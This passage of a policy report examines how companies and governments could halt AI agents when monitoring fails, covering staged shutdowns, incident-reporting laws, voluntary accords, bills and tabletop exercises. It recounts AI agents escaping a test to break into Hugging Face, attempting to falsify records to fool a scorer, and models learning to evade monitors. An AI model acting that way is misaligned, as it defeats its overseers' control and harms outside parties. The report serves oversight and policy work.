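The calculation leaves out alarm fatigue, which frequent needless stops would make worse. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives. Repeated automatic stops during training may also teach a model to evade the monitor that triggers them, so Anthropic modified the version of its monitor that it uses in training to avoid rewarding evasion.

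An automatic stop also gives attackers a new target. If a hospital's AI shuts down whenever its monitor fails, anyone who can disable the monitor can shut down the AI. Petrie likewise wants to prevent attackers from using the security circuits to block legitimate users. Such an attack would mostly delay a research project, but in an emergency service people could die.

### Stopping by degrees

A middle course is to stop high-risk work, keep essential services running with fewer permissions, and require separate approval to restart the rest. OpenAI did something similar after the July incident. It paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then decided separately whether each workload could resume. It gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to the more secure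 environments.

OpenAI's staff had time to make those decisions. In a sudden outage, software would have to sort the work within seconds, using a list people had prepared in advance. Every team has a reason to call its own work essential, so the company needs a strict test, such as whether somebody could be hurt within hours if the system stopped.

An essential service can still do harm without monitoring, so it should lose some permissions when monitoring fails. A hospital assistant might still read records and suggest which patients to see first, but not change records or order treatment. Staff would have to confirm its suggestions, and Waymo's backlog shows that they could fall behind. The limits must also work without the failed monitor. If the access controls have failed too, the company may have to either stop the system completely or leave it with full permissions.

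How an agent stops also matters. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves, which was safer than leaving them at junctions. An AI agent that stops halfway through updating a database could leave it unusable. Operators could cut the agent's outside access immediately but give it a few minutes to finish or undo the update.

Restarting needs its own approval because the team waiting to resume has the most to gain from a quick decision. OpenAI's tests, for example, had resumed only days before the break-in at Hugging Face. The approver should come from another team and check what the agents did while nobody was watching.

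### Eight hours without monitors

Imagine a faulty update disables a company's monitors from midnight until 8 a.m. The company runs an assistant that helps hospitals decide which emergency patients to see first, and 1,000 research agents that can execute code. The table gives the agents' unmonitored work in hours at full speed.

| Policy | Agents' unmonitored work | Effect on hospitals |
|---|---|---|
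| Everything continues | 8,000 hours | full service without monitoring |
| Everything stops at once | none | no service for at least 8 hours |
| Staff stop everything after 30 minutes | 500 hours | no service for at least 7.5 hours |
| Research chips slow to a fifth of their speed | 1,600 hours | full service without monitoring |
| Chips have three-day licences, which nobody renews during the outage | about 7,560 hours | capacity falls by up to 11 per cent |
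| Research stops at once and hospitals keep a limited service | none | suggestions only, which staff must confirm |

The licence figures assume that expiry dates are spread evenly over three days, so only about a ninth of the chips would stop before morning.

If agents try something forbidden once in every 1,000 hours of work, stopping after 30 minutes would reduce the average number of attempts from 8 to 0.5, but the chance of at least one attempt would still be 39 per cent.

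The middle course does best in this example partly because it is easy to tell which agents are essential. If the company had wrongly labelled 50 of the research agents as essential and left them with full permissions, they would have done 400 hours of unmonitored work, almost as much as all 1,000 agents would do in the half-hour before staff stopped them.

Security agents are harder to classify, because they need powerful permissions and the company may need these agents to find out why the monitors failed. They could keep reading logs and suggesting repairs while a person approves every change.

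The limited hospital service should also have an end time. If the monitors were still down at 8 a.m., a senior manager would have to approve any extension. Otherwise an exception meant for one night could last for months, as the wrong setting on Anthropic's contractor platforms did.

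## What have governments and companies prepared for an AI emergency?

By December 2026, governments had done more to ensure they would hear about an AI emergency than to ensure anyone could stop it. California had a reporting law in force, and New York's was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws rely on the company to notice an incident and halt it, and it is unclear whether either would have required OpenAI to report the break-in of July 2026. Bills in Congress would give officials power to intervene, but none had become law.

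### Who must report, and how fast

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers companies that train "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds:

- Somebody accesses, alters or copies model weights without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
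- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve an AI model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

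The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies these definitions but sets a shorter deadline. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, gives them two to fifteen days to report, according to Jones Day's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

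| Rule | Usual deadline | Deadline for the most urgent cases | The clock starts when the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | 24 hours, if death or serious injury is imminent | discovers the incident |
| New York (from 2027) | 72 hours | 24 hours, if death or serious injury is imminent | determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, up to 15 for some other harms | 2 days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | becomes aware of the incident |

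When New York's deadline starts running may matter as much as the fact that it is shorter. A company in California could argue that it has not discovered an incident until it finishes investigating. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points out that the EU Code also covers cases where a company reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm.

The penalties are small. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the revenue of any company large enough to be fined. New York can seek up to $3 million for repeat violations. In both states, smaller companies that train frontier models must report incidents but face no fine for failing to.

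Both states also let members of the public report incidents. Hugging Face could have used such a channel in July, since it noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. But officials are only required to review reports from developers and may choose whether to review the others, so a victim's warning could wait unreviewed while the company responsible has reported nothing.

Prompt reporting also helps preserve evidence. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that clues to the early stages of an incident are often scattered, and companies may overwrite them before they realise anything is wrong. The European Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one.

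### Would the July incident have counted?

Critics of the state laws think the July incident shows that the thresholds are too high. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, told Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported". Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version the legislature first passed would have required disclosure, and blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, also considers the gap a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

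The laws are somewhat broader than their critics suggest. A single injury counts if it results from loss of control, and some deception counts even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI's agents had tried to falsify their records during a test designed to measure hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could argue that the fourth category, which covers deception, applied. But the agents seemed to be trying to fool an automated scorer rather than OpenAI, and the state would also have to show that the deception materially raised the risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI makes the first judgment about whether it was the target and whether the risk was high enough.

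There is a reasonable case for a high reporting threshold. A California Assembly analysis describes the purpose of reporting as tracking "severe or high-risk events". If companies had to report every agent that left its test environment, a small office could end up with a backlog like the one software maintainers now have. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company. Anthropic's search of its own transcripts produced millions of flags but found only four serious break-ins.

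However, reports of minor incidents may be the only ones that arrive in time to prevent harm. The table shows when reports would have been due if the rules had covered OpenAI's agents. It counts the deadlines from 27 June, when on-call staff traced suspicious activity to the agents, and from 20 July, when OpenAI connected them to Hugging Face.

| Clock starts | New York (72 hours) | EU Code (5 days) | California (15 days) |
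|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 20 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

The agents were inside Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. A report of the June activity could have reached officials before the break-in under the two shorter deadlines, but they would still have needed to understand it and persuade OpenAI to act. A report of the break-in would have come too late under any of the rules. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, sooner than any of these deadlines would have required.

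Companies could prevent most of the overload by sending brief regular summaries of near misses and saving urgent reports for serious cases. California already requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The assessments cover risks such as a model getting around oversight, but they don't have to list individual incidents.

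OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53, a bill the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Promises and plans

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. It originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in December:

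| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a review by an independent board committee |

The AI labs' auditors have no stated deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The audits will be most useful if they test whether a lab can reach its on-call staff and find and stop every running copy of a model.

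Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Two weeks before the signing, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary transparency would fall short without binding federal standards, and asked for mandatory independent audits. ARI (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, published the letter. The December deadlines make the accord easier to check, but a company can still miss one without breaking the law.

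State law gives company incident plans more force. Large developers in California must publish a safety framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and the state can fine a company that does not follow its own framework. But a precise promise, such as stopping agents within 30 minutes, creates more legal risk than a vague one. To discourage vagueness, the New York State Senate's text requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, whereas California requires them to describe only how they "approach" it.

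New York will also require each large developer to name three contacts for official inquiries. But the law does not require them to answer at night or have the authority to stop a model.

### Working out who is responsible

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report on four runs of an exercise, shows why such a channel is needed. Participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system acting alone. Retaliation that might make sense against a government would be a disastrous mistake if no government had ordered the attack.

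In July, OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to connect the attack to its own agents. Two governments in conflict might not wait that long. A communication channel lets one ask the other for an explanation, but a denial would prove little, since a guilty government would also deny involvement. Logs that both sides could check would be more useful, but sharing them could reveal secrets about models or security.

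*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. The listing may help officials decide who is in charge, but it is not evidence that they have rehearsed a response.

### Who could order a halt?

For most AI systems, the company is still the only body prepared to stop them quickly. The reporting laws in California and New York let officials receive, review and pass on reports, but don't let them order a company to stop a model. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. That power is poorly suited to a model that a company uses only internally.

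*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main AI proposals that members of Congress had in December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main approach | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | independent evaluations | no binding federal safety standards |
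| MONITOR Act | approval required before release | relies on independent organisations for testing |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | government evaluators inside companies, binding standards and emergency orders to halt | most measures would start after 18 months |

Blocking a release would not have prevented the July break-in, because the main model was never released. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to filling this gap. It would require tests before internal use and would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halt orders almost as soon as it passed. But for the first 18 months, the Secretary might have no evaluators inside the companies, and would probably have to rely on the developer's own account to decide when to issue an order.

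### What the exercises found

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that RAND Europe ran with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each one, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members during a crisis in which criminals used a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. Halfway through, a competing model appeared with the same abilities and few safety limits. Anyone could download it, so pressuring one developer no longer helped.

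In the story, the officials had no agreed point at which an AI incident became a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They could not assess the model independently and had to rely on information the developer chose to share. Their government had also funded the developer, so acting against the company meant harming it and admitting a failure. International negotiations moved too slowly to help.

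These findings come from three groups working through one invented scenario about human criminals, so they cannot show how often governments would make the same mistakes or whether a rogue deployment would cause different ones. They are consistent with earlier research on loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear threshold for starting an emergency response. It recommended that developers practise their escalation procedures regularly, and warned that containment might fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone detected it.

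A good plan also has to cover the possibility that nobody can regain control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second group, the useful measures are those taken beforehand, such as making critical systems harder for an AI to attack. Many participants in the exercise on rogue agents similarly thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread widely, so they wanted stronger infrastructure and a detailed response plan before any crisis.

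### Would the agencies still be working?

Governments can lose much of their workforce without a disaster. When Congress fails to approve a US agency's budget, the agency must send home staff whose work the law does not treat as urgent. Before funding lapsed on 1 October 2025, CISA planned to keep 889 of its 2,540 employees (35 per cent) working. The lapse lasted 43 days. Another began in February 2026, limited to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA.

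In 2025, a law that protected companies when they shared information about cyber threats expired at the same time as government funding, because the budget bill that would have extended both had stalled. This was a common-cause failure of government oversight, because one political dispute reduced staff at the agency that receives these warnings and weakened the legal protection for companies that send them.

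The remaining staff could still do urgent work. Two weeks into the 2025 lapse, CISA ordered federal agencies to secure their F5 network equipment after an intruder stole some of the company's source code. In January 2019, during an earlier lapse, CISA issued an emergency order about attackers tampering with the internet's address system. Routine protections suffered more. More than 80 security certificates on government websites expired during that earlier lapse.

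Neither emergency order is good evidence that attackers waited for a lapse in government funding. F5 had found its intruder in August, before the funding ran out, and researchers traced the address tampering back to 2017. Budget deadlines are public, so an attacker could plan for a funding lapse more easily than for a hurricane. An understaffed agency may record fewer attacks, so a fair test of whether attackers wait for lapses would need records from companies whose staffing had not changed.

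New AI regulators could have the same weakness. All three proposals in Congress would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose funding can also lapse. New York will charge large developers for the cost of its office, but the state may still need a budget to spend that money. California chose its Office of Emergency Services, which is used to urgent calls but also coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires, so an AI report could arrive when the office is busiest.

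### Keeping emergency powers temporary

A government with the power to halt AI in an emergency could misuse that power, perhaps to punish a company it disliked or to cut off a service people use for information. The European exercises also point to the opposite danger, that a government might protect a company it had funded. In either case, an emergency makes the decision harder for outsiders to check.

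Emergencies can also loosen oversight of companies, as happened in 2020 when the United States paused environmental enforcement during the pandemic. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. If federal officials hired an AI company to help in a crisis, the contract could override some of the company's duties to the state just as the company began unusually risky work.

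Time limits on emergency powers are the usual protection, but they work better if officials need somebody else's consent to continue. In the United Kingdom, emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. In the United States, a president can renew a national emergency every year, and Congress can end it early only by passing a law, which the president can veto. An emergency declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

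A halt order that expired automatically while the danger remained could open an attack window. To reduce that risk, the order might expire after two weeks unless a court or an independent body confirmed it, with the decision due several days before the deadline. Courts can sometimes rule quickly, even in constitutional cases. In 1952 the US Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills less than two months after it began. Even so, that would be a long wait for a company whose main product had been shut down.

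Reviewing emergency decisions afterward depends on records. California law lets companies remove sensitive details from the safety documents they publish, but they must explain what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Governments could similarly keep a full record of each emergency order, including who gave it, what evidence they had and when it would end. Reviewers would need access to that record. California's incident reports are exempt from its public records law, and the yearly summaries that begin in 2027 will combine cases and remove names, so the public could not use them to judge whether a particular halt was justified.
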